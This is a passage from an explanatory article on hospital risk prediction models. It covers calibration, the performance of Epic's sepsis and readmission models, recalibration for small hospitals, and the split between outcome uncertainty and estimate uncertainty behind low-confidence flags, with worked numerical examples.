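# Uncertainty Estimates in Hospital Risk Prediction and the Case for Flagging Low-Confidence Patients

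## Hospital risk scores and the low-confidence flag

A hospital risk score is a statistical model's estimate, computed from a patient's electronic health record, of how likely a particular event is within a fixed period. The event is usually a return to hospital soon after discharge, an unplanned move to intensive care, death during the stay, or sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Staff use the score to decide who gets a follow-up call, closer observation or early antibiotics. The score can be badly wrong for patients whose records are half-empty or who differ from the people whose data the developers used, yet it looks the same on the screen as any other score. A low-confidence flag is a mark showing the clinician that the model's estimate for a patient is unreliable.

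Most American hospitals now use predictive models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a government-funded survey of non-federal acute care hospitals. About half of the hospitals replied, and the survey team weighted the answers to correct for that. In 2024, 71% reported using predictive AI within their record system, up from 66% a year earlier. The survey's definition of predictive AI includes older statistical methods as well as machine learning. Among the hospitals with any such model, 92% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients and 87% to find high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61%. Predictive AI was more common in hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Of the hospitals using it,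 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most.

### From the record to a decision

Duke University Health System in North Carolina uses a readmission score built by Epic, the company that supplies its record software. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes two years of its use at Duke's three hospitals. The model uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines, clinical orders and past use of health care. Epic fitted it on data from four hospitals with a form of regression that gives each variable a weight and drops those that add little. The software recomputes the score, on a scale from 0 to 100, every four hours during the stay. Epic does not allow Duke to publish the variables or their weights.

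A model of this kind needs a precisely defined outcome and a time window. Duke defined the outcome as an unplanned inpatient readmission to one of its own three hospitals within 30 days of discharge. Patients readmitted elsewhere were therefore counted as not readmitted, so the recorded rate of 10–12% is lower than the true rate by an unknown amount.

A risk estimate is the probability of an outcome that the model predicts for one patient, such as an 18% chance of readmission within 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, predicted and observed risks agree, so about 18 of every 100 patients with that estimate will be readmitted within that time.

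To act on risk estimates, a hospital needs a risk threshold, the estimate at or above which it acts. Duke based its threshold on staff capacity. Case managers and clinicians judged that they could arrange extra help for about a quarter of discharges, so the hospitals set the threshold at 21, where the top quarter of scores began. The work list shows patients in that quarter in red, the next quarter in yellow and the rest in green. A hospital with twice as many case managers could have set a lower threshold with the same model and patients.

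When the score marked a patient red, Duke's general medicine teams could refer them to intensive case management, book a clinic visit within seven days, have a pharmacist check their medicines before discharge, and phone them within 48 hours. The score only matters if staff look at it, and over time they did so less. Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, held workshops with Duke staff and learned that many did not know the score existed, after years of turnover and the disruption of COVID-19. Some case managers had absorbed what the red mark meant and no longer needed it.

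Hospitals also choose how a score reaches people. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists pop-up alerts, passive displays, ranked work lists, links to ready-made orders, and messages to a particular team. Pop-ups are the most common form of alert, and staff soon tire of them. In one deployment in the review, an early warning alert fired more than 175,000 times, nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and transfers to intensive care and deaths did not measurably change. Any flag about confidence would have to compete with such alerts for staff attention.

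### Measuring a score on 1,000 discharges

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients, of whom 150 come back within 30 days. Its model estimates each patient's risk of coming back, and the hospital acts when the estimate is 20% or higher.

| Risk estimate | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or above | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| Below 20% | 70 | 680 | 750 |
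| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the model places above the threshold, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The *false negative rate* is the remaining share, 70 of 150, or 47%. These 70 patients went home without the call and were readmitted. *Positive predictive value* is the share of patients above the threshold who have the event, here 80 of 250, or 32%. The other 170 got a call that was unnecessary for preventing readmission.

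Raising a risk score's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports this trade-off for a score that predicts deterioration on the wards. Raising the threshold from 93 to 97 increased the positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2% but lowered sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, independent of any single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the event, here readmission, who are falsely flagged, across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect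 ranking scores 1.

The invented hospital has 150 × 850 = 127,500 pairs of one returning patient and one non-returning patient. In 80 × 680 = 54,400 of them, only the returning patient is above the threshold, so the model orders the pair correctly. In 70 × 170 = 11,900, only the other patient is above it, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 61,200, both patients are on the same side of the threshold, and their order can't be determined from the table. If the model gets half of those right, its AUROC is 0.67. Duke's model had an AUROC of 0.716 to 0.760 across the three hospitals, with a positive predictive value of about 22–25%.

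None of these measures counts the patients who are helped. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable. If the same share applies to the 80 patients the hypothetical model catches, about 22 of their readmissions are preventable, and a phone call will not prevent all of those.

### How the four outcomes differ

The other three outcomes are rarer than readmission and leave staff far less time to respond. The figures for them come from two large studies. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters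 in four health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version.

| Outcome | Base rate (share of patients with the event) | Time to act | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 10–12% (Gallagher and colleagues) | Days | Call, clinic visit, medicines check, case management |
| Transfer from ward to intensive care | 3.6% (Edelson and colleagues) | Hours | Rapid response nurse, closer observation, earlier transfer |
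| Death in hospital | 2.1% (Edelson and colleagues) | Hours if the decline is reversible, otherwise the length of the stay | Escalate care, or talk with the patient about its goals |
| Sepsis | 2.2–7.1% by site (Wong and colleagues) | Hours | Cultures, lactate test, antibiotics |

A low base rate reduces the positive predictive value even when the model ranks patients well. If the invented model kept its sensitivity of 53% and its false alarms among 20% of patients without the event, but the event occurred in 30 of 1,000 patients, it would catch 16 of the 30 and raise 194 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in twelve would be right. Real sepsis scores have the same problem. Epic's model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, well above that of Duke's readmission model, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

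The effect reverses when an event is common. *A Readmission Risk Model for Hospitalized Patients Receiving Dialysis* applied Duke's readmission score to dialysis patients. The model performed worse in this group, but dialysis patients return to hospital more often, so the positive predictive value of a red mark was higher, at 33% compared with 27% in the comparison group.

A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on whether the evaluator counts hospital stays or individual predictions. A model may produce a new score every 15 minutes, and an evaluator can check whether any alert during the stay was right or whether each prediction was. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% per stay and about 4% per prediction, which is roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The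 per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences.

A correct alert is useful only if it comes early enough for staff to act. Edelson and colleagues compared scores at two thresholds. At the higher one, the median time between the first alert and the deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, the best score, and one hour for Epic's Deterioration Index. Earlier research that they cite suggests that moving a patient to intensive care within four to six hours of the first signs may improve outcomes, so an hour's notice leaves little time to act. They also found that the National Early Warning Score, a points system that a nurse can work out by hand from vital signs, ranked patients better than two of the three proprietary AI scores.

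Death in hospital differs from the other predicted outcomes because the right response may have nothing to do with preventing it. Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, piloted a mortality model to prompt conversations with seriously ill transferred patients about what they wanted from treatment. A false alarm there leads to a hard conversation somewhat early. A false alarm for sepsis can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and a missed case can delay needed antibiotics by hours.

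### The forms of a low-confidence flag

Suppose one of the 1,000 patients has an estimated risk of 18%, just under the threshold for a follow-up call. A low-confidence flag would mean that this estimate may be wrong for this patient. The flag isn't needed for the uncertainty about whether the patient will come back, which would exist even if the true risk were exactly 18%.

The mildest form of flag is an interval beside the score, such as 18% with a plausible range of 9% to 31%. The clinician still has the estimate and can see that the range crosses the threshold. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) shows where such a range might come from. The researchers resampled a heart disease dataset 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each sample, and collected the risk estimates for two patients. The average risks were close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was about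 twice as large for one patient as for the other (15.3 against 7.6 percentage points). They suggested marking the patient with the wider spread as needing more information before anyone makes a decision.

A warning goes a step further by keeping the 18% on the screen and adding a message, perhaps that key blood results are missing or that the model's training data included few similar patients. The warning can also trigger another check automatically. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis system that sends scores in a high-uncertainty range to a language model, which weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as pulmonary embolism or heart failure.

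The hospital can also hide the score. Epic's developers found that their sepsis scores varied widely in the first hour for patients without a complete blood count, and they recommend discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this recommendation in their evaluation, which excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had a usable score for them. The accuracy figures above describe only the remaining patients.

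When a score is hidden, the empty box might mean an unreliable estimate, a slow computer or a patient whom nobody has entered yet. An explicit label removes the ambiguity. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, marks some patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed it on records of 515,720 patients from two health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). The label is meant for patients whose records differ from the data the model learned from. Records can differ because of typing errors and missing values as well as unusual illness. Hiding the score and labelling the patient indeterminate are both forms of abstention, in which the model withholds its estimate and leaves the judgement to a person.

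All of these are meant to prompt a clinician who knows an estimate is uncertain to order another test or ask a colleague, as doctors already do with puzzling cases. Kompa and colleagues argue that this would make medical models safer and give staff better grounds to trust them. For it to work, the flag must identify patients whose estimates are actually wrong, and the clinician must then judge their risk more accurately than the score did.

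## Calibration of predicted risks

A hospital can check a model's calibration only on groups of patients, because any one patient either comes back or does not. Calibration differs from ranking, which the AUROC measures. Halving all of a perfectly calibrated model's estimates would make them too low but would not change the AUROC.

Poor calibration changes whom doctors treat. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which an earlier study compared on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

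### Four levels of calibration

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a model as calibrated if P[Y=1 | S=r] = r for every value of r, where S is the risk estimate and Y=1 means the event happened. Van Calster and colleagues treat this as one of four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Suppose the invented hospital tries a simpler score on its 1,000 discharges, one that gives every patient an estimate of 5%, 20% or 40%.

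| Risk estimate | Patients | Expected to come back | Came back | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 48 | 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 30 | 15% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 72 | 36% |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 15% |

Of the 200 patients with an estimated risk of 20%, 40 were expected to come back and 30 did. The score overestimated their risk by five percentage points, but the sample is small. A 95% confidence interval around the observed 15% runs from about 10% to 20%, so chance could almost explain the gap.

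*Mean calibration* requires only that the average estimate equal the overall event rate. The three-value score meets this requirement, with 150 expected returns and 150 actual ones. A model that gives all 1,000 patients a 15% risk also meets it, but that model is useless because it does not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, and nobody gets a follow-up call because every estimate is below the 20% threshold.

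*Weak calibration* also requires that the estimates be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Analysts test it by fitting a line to the patients' outcomes:

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the risk estimate

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration slope is β, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is fixed at 1, and its target is 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one means it underestimates risk. The three-value score has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.72. Readers should check which sign convention a study uses, because *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* uses a positive intercept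 to mean overestimation.

*Moderate calibration* is the formal definition above: among patients with an estimate of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event, and the same holds for every other estimate. The three-value score fails at all three values. For a model with many possible estimates, analysts draw a calibration curve, with the estimate on the horizontal axis and the smoothed observed proportion on the vertical axis. A moderately calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. At a readmission rate of 15%, that takes more than 1,300 discharges, so the invented hospital's 1,000 are too few. The model that gives everyone 15% is moderately calibrated, since 15% of its patients were readmitted, so calibration is of little use unless the model also separates patients by risk.

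*Strong calibration* requires the estimate to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. Suppose the hospital lowers its estimate for the middle 200 patients from 20% to 15%, the share who came back. Among the 40 on dialysis, 14 came back (35%), and among the other 160, 16 did (10%). The 15% estimate is right for the 200 together but too low for the dialysis patients and too high for the rest. With a threshold of 20%, the dialysis patients would not get a call despite their 35% risk, and a calibration check on all 200 would not reveal the problem.

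### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses a calibration curve into one number. The analyst sorts patients into K groups by their estimates, takes the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − p_k|, summed over the groups k = 1 to K

Here n_k is the number of patients in group k, N is the total number of patients, and o_k and p_k are the group's observed event rate and average estimated risk. For the three-value score, the ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6 percentage points, or 0.036. The useless model that gives everyone 15% has an ECE of 0.

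An ECE is also hard to interpret without the event rate. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospital network in Massachusetts. The ECE was between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the definition of sepsis, and only 1.2–2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. At a rate of 2.9%, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.029, better than the real model's 0.05. The researchers had rescaled the model's 0–100 score to run from 0 to 1, though they state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

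### Why calibration fails in hospitals

A model can be miscalibrated from the start if the modelling method is too flexible for the amount of data. It then fits random noise, and its risk estimates for new patients are too extreme. Even a sound model can be poorly calibrated at a hospital with different patients. For example, a model developed at a university hospital, where the event may be more common, can overestimate risk at a regional hospital. Differences in measurement can also affect calibration, since two laboratories may use test kits that give systematically different results.

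It is hard to guess in advance whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk in new patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the condition. The model overestimated risk among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though the condition was more common there, at 44%, which might suggest the opposite error.

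Calibration can depend as much on how a hospital organises care as on who its patients are. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* presents a model for patients recovering from aortic repair. At the developers' own hospital, the calibration intercept was 0.005 and the slope 1.007, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. At a second hospital, the slope was still 0.859, but the intercept was 1.633, so a patient with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk of more than 50%. The researchers suggest differences in care pathways, discharge policies and referrals as likely reasons.

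Practice also changes over time within one hospital, and the resulting loss of agreement between predicted and observed risk is called calibration drift. AUROC alone can miss it. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* tested several models on 4,878 intensive care patients from a separate period. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the most stable AUROC, at 0.78, but was poorly calibrated. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift weekly over less than six months and found none, but they tracked only ranking and precision, which does not rule out calibration drift.

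### Treatment hidden in the estimate

Developers fit risk models to records of patients whom doctors were already treating. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the predicted risk a risk "under current care", meaning the chance of the event if doctors keep treating such patients as they did in the historical data. Clinicians often want to know the patient's risk without treatment, which these models do not estimate.

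One well-known model estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely send home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care that worked. Sending them home because of the low estimate would have deprived them of that care. The estimate could therefore have been perfectly calibrated on the historical data and still have led to a dangerous decision.

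Adding treatment to the model as a variable does not solve the problem. The PREDICT model from New Zealand gives a 15% five-year cardiovascular risk to a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. If the medication box is unticked, the estimate falls to 11%, but stopping the tablets would not lower her risk. The model does not record past high blood pressure, which raises risk and is more common among people who take the tablets. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate the risk under each treatment option separately, which requires suitable data and methods for inferring cause and effect.

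Once a hospital acts on a score, the readmissions it prevents distort the score's measured calibration. Suppose the invented hospital has 200 patients with a correct estimate of 22%, so 44 would come back without help. All of them get a follow-up call, which prevents eight readmissions, so 36 patients (18%) come back. The model now seems to overestimate their risk. If the hospital lowers the estimate to 18%, these patients fall below the 20% threshold and lose the calls, and their risk returns to 22%. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox.

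Sepsis alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis counts a patient only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their validation, which used data from after the alerts had gone live. They found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly from historical levels, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

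### Recalibration and the data it needs

Recalibration adjusts a model's estimates to match local outcomes. The hospital first records the model's estimate and the actual outcome for a series of its own patients, ideally before anyone acts on the score. An analyst then chooses how much of the model to change. The smallest change shifts only the intercept, which raises or lowers all the estimates together. Platt's method, a common next option, uses both α and β from the line above. The largest change re-estimates the weight of every variable. After any of these changes, the analyst checks the corrected estimates on later patients.

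The three-value score already has an intercept of 0, so shifting the intercept would not improve it. Platt's method gives α = −0.41 and β = 0.72. An estimate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, so the corrected log-odds are −0.41 + 0.72 × (−1.39) = −1.41, which is a risk of 19.7%. Similarly, 5% becomes 7.4% and 40% becomes 33.1%. The ECE falls from 3.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while the ranking of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. But the 200 patients whose estimate drops from 20% to 19.7% no longer get a follow-up call. The slope and intercept now equal their ideal values for these 1,000 patients, yet the middle group's estimate is still almost five percentage points too high. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good slope and intercept do not guarantee a good calibration curve.

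Small hospitals may not have enough patients to produce well-calibrated models. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied the LACE+ index, a readmission score used at one urban academic hospital and two mostly rural ones in Tennessee. They compared the sample size calculated from a published guideline with each hospital's average number of patients per year.

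| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available per year |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | about 14,200 | 42,303 |
| Larger rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

At its 2024 volume, the smaller rural hospital would need almost ten years to collect enough patients, by which time its practice would have changed. Pooling all three hospitals' data did not help, because 88–97% of the pooled patients came from the urban centre. Recalibrating on the few local patients moved the rural hospitals closer to the target on average but made the results more erratic. Duplicating local records to reach the required number worked for the larger rural hospital but not for the smaller one.

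Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks using a public intensive care database, where recalibrating on scarce local data had mixed results. They measured how far each hospital's calibration intercept and slope were from the ideal values of 0 and 1. In the north-eastern network, no hospital had enough patients, yet local recalibration cut the distance at the three smaller sites from 0.90, 1.07 and 0.98 to 0.21, 0.20 and 0.50. In the southern network, the one site short of patients did worse with local recalibration (0.77) than with the main hospital's correction (0.20). Artificial patient records generated by neural networks helped in some cases and not in others. A small hospital therefore can't assume that local recalibration will improve its calibration, and it may have too few patients to check.

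Refitting the whole model doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden* re-estimated every weight in a mortality score for children in intensive care. The refitted score had an AUROC of 0.94 but still fitted poorly for high-risk children treated outside specialist paediatric units. The fit improved when the researchers left out 417 admissions after which the child arrived at another intensive care unit within 12 hours of discharge, which suggests a problem with the records as well as with the model.

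### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its first author, Andrew Wong, also led the four-system validation of the second version. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

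Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, against the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold score of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all cases. The researchers checked calibration with plots and judged it poor. Part of the gap with Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

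Later studies of the first version mostly found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three of them and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Another study found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than chance, when it counted only scores from before treatment began. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

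Epic's second version, from 2022, is a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. It ranks patients better than the first version, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 against 0.65–0.84 in Wong and colleagues' validation. Its scores still can't be read as probabilities. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 30 would have been above the threshold at Michigan and below it at Emory. Wong and colleagues published calibration plots for each site but no slope, intercept or ECE.

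Dutta and colleagues found that fewer than half of patients with even very high scores developed sepsis, and describe the calibration as relatively poor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model, tested at Tufts Medicine without local training, had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53. The researchers did not measure calibration.

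### Calibration in recent readmission and deterioration studies

Most validations of readmission and deterioration scores leave out calibration. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.70 for the readmission model and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, but too few studies reported calibration for them to analyse it.

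Studies that do mention calibration often rely on weak evidence. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (2025) tested the LACE index, an older relative of LACE+, at an Australian hospital. The AUROC was 0.61, and the researchers called the calibration acceptable based on a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Van Calster and colleagues advise against that test because it depends on arbitrary groupings, has little power to detect miscalibration and does not show its type.

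A Chinese study, *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models* (2026), tested its models on 22,079 patients from a later period. The researchers inferred good calibration from a Brier score of 0.136. This score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and it depends on both calibration and ranking. In the invented hospital, the useless model that gives everyone 15% has a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Brown and colleagues' study of LACE+ is much more informative because it reports slopes and intercepts for each hospital.

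A deterioration score may not be a probability. According to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, eCART's developers trained its fifth version on data thinned so that half of the records involved a deterioration, then rescaled the output to run from 0 to 100. A nurse who read a score of 93 as a 93% risk would overestimate the risk about tenfold, because only 9% of alerts at that threshold are correct.

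### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

TRIPOD, a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, recommends reporting calibration. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, also covers machine learning. It keeps calibration among the performance measures and asks for confidence intervals around the results, including those for important subgroups. The checklist leaves researchers a lot of freedom. Dutta and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both followed it, but Dutta and colleagues gave an ECE, while Wong and colleagues gave only plots in a supplement.

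PROBAST is a tool for judging whether a prediction study is at high risk of bias. Its 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, has separate questions about model development and evaluation, and leaving calibration out of the evaluation counts against the study. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 606 Covid-19 prognostic models that rated 545 of them at high risk of bias.

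Riley and colleagues argue that appraisers should also consider uncertainty about individual patients, and should rate a model as high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, for example because its developers had few patients, especially if nobody has validated it well elsewhere. A confidence interval around a slope or an AUROC describes the model's performance across a group. Two well-calibrated models can still give the same patient very different estimates.

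## Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the risk

The 18% estimate leaves a doctor uncertain in two ways. Even if the 18% is right, the doctor does not know whether the patient will come back. This is outcome uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric. The doctor also does not know whether the 18% is right, since the true figure for such patients may be 10% or 30%. This is estimate uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, the only kind a low-confidence flag concerns.

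Riley and colleagues show how a doctor might explain outcome uncertainty to a patient. The model predicts that of 100 people with the patient's characteristics, 70 will be alive in five years and 30 will be dead, but the doctor can't tell which group the patient will be in. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, attribute such limits to measurement error, natural systems too complex for any model to capture fully, and processes that may be inherently random, such as genetic mutation. Readmission could also depend on a fall on the stairs or a prescription that the patient never collects.

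### An average over plausible models

Many models can fit the same hospital records about equally well, and each may give the 18% patient a different risk. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, write the combined estimate as an average over all of them:

p(y = 1 | x) = ∫ f(x, w) p(w) dw

Here x is the patient's record, w is one possible set of model weights, f(x, w) is the risk estimate those weights produce, and p(w) is how plausible the weights are after training. In practice, researchers average the estimates from a limited number of models. Outcome uncertainty is present in every f(x, w), because each is a probability and not a yes or no. Estimate uncertainty is the spread of f(x, w) across models. The average discards that spread, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell how much of each kind of uncertainty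 there is.

A formula for variance separates the two. Let Y be 1 if the patient comes back and 0 if not, and let Θ be the patient's unknown risk, which takes a different value under each plausible model:

Var(Y) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ)

E is an average over the plausible models. E[Θ(1 − Θ)] is the outcome uncertainty and Var(Θ) is the estimate uncertainty. They always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average risk estimate, so the total depends only on m.

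Suppose five models give the 18% patient risks of 9%, 12%, 16%, 22% and 31%. The average is 18% and the total uncertainty is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, of which 0.141 is outcome uncertainty and 0.006 is estimate uncertainty, Var(Θ). *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) interprets Var(Θ) as how much the expected squared error, which the Brier score averages, would fall if someone learned the true risk. For this patient, that is about 4%. Almost all the uncertainty is about what will happen, yet two of the five models put the patient above the 20% threshold for a follow-up call.

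### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical patients show where the distinction matters. The *well-studied patient* resembles thousands of earlier patients, half of whom returned to the hospital. The *rare patient* resembles almost no one in the data. The *low-risk patient* has a low average risk estimate with a wide range around it.

| Patient | Estimates from five models | Average | Outcome uncertainty | Estimate uncertainty | Total |
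|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Rare | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.250 |
| Low-risk | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1.3%, 8% | 2% | 0.0187 | 0.0009 | 0.0196 |

The well-studied patient has the largest outcome uncertainty possible for a yes-or-no event and no estimate uncertainty. Flagging this patient would be a mistake, because the 50% is as reliable as an estimate can be. The rare patient has the same average risk and the same total uncertainty, but the 50% is little more than a guess, and a screen that shows only "50%" doesn't distinguish the two patients. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction* (2026) argues more generally that a model trained on few similar patients should give a wider interval.

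Both kinds of uncertainty occur in real data. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* estimates a 44.3% probability of allergic sensitisation for people with mid-range levels of the antibody IgE and normal counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The researchers attribute that figure to a real mixture of sensitised and non-sensitised people. Their estimate for people with low IgE and very high eosinophil counts is much less certain because it is based on only 36 participants.

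The low-risk patient is harder to classify. In absolute terms, the estimate uncertainty is less than a sixth of the 18% patient's, but the highest estimate is 80 times the lowest. For readmission, all five estimates are far below 20%, so the spread wouldn't change the decision. If the event were sepsis and staff acted at 5%, one of the five estimates would be high enough to prompt action. Riley and colleagues describe a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy, but if he is 40 and healthy, he might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. So the width of an interval isn't enough to decide whether an estimate deserves a flag.

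Variance is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. A model arguably knows least when every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, but *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard introduction to the subject, points out that variance isn't largest in that case. It is about 0.083, compared with 0.25 if half the models predicted 0% and the other half 100%.

### Why distance from 50% is a poor guide

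A simpler way to measure confidence uses only one model and treats estimates near 50% as uncertain and estimates near 0% or 100% as certain. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) gives this approach some support. It tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy and found that both kinds of uncertainty were highest near 50% and fell towards 0% and 100%.

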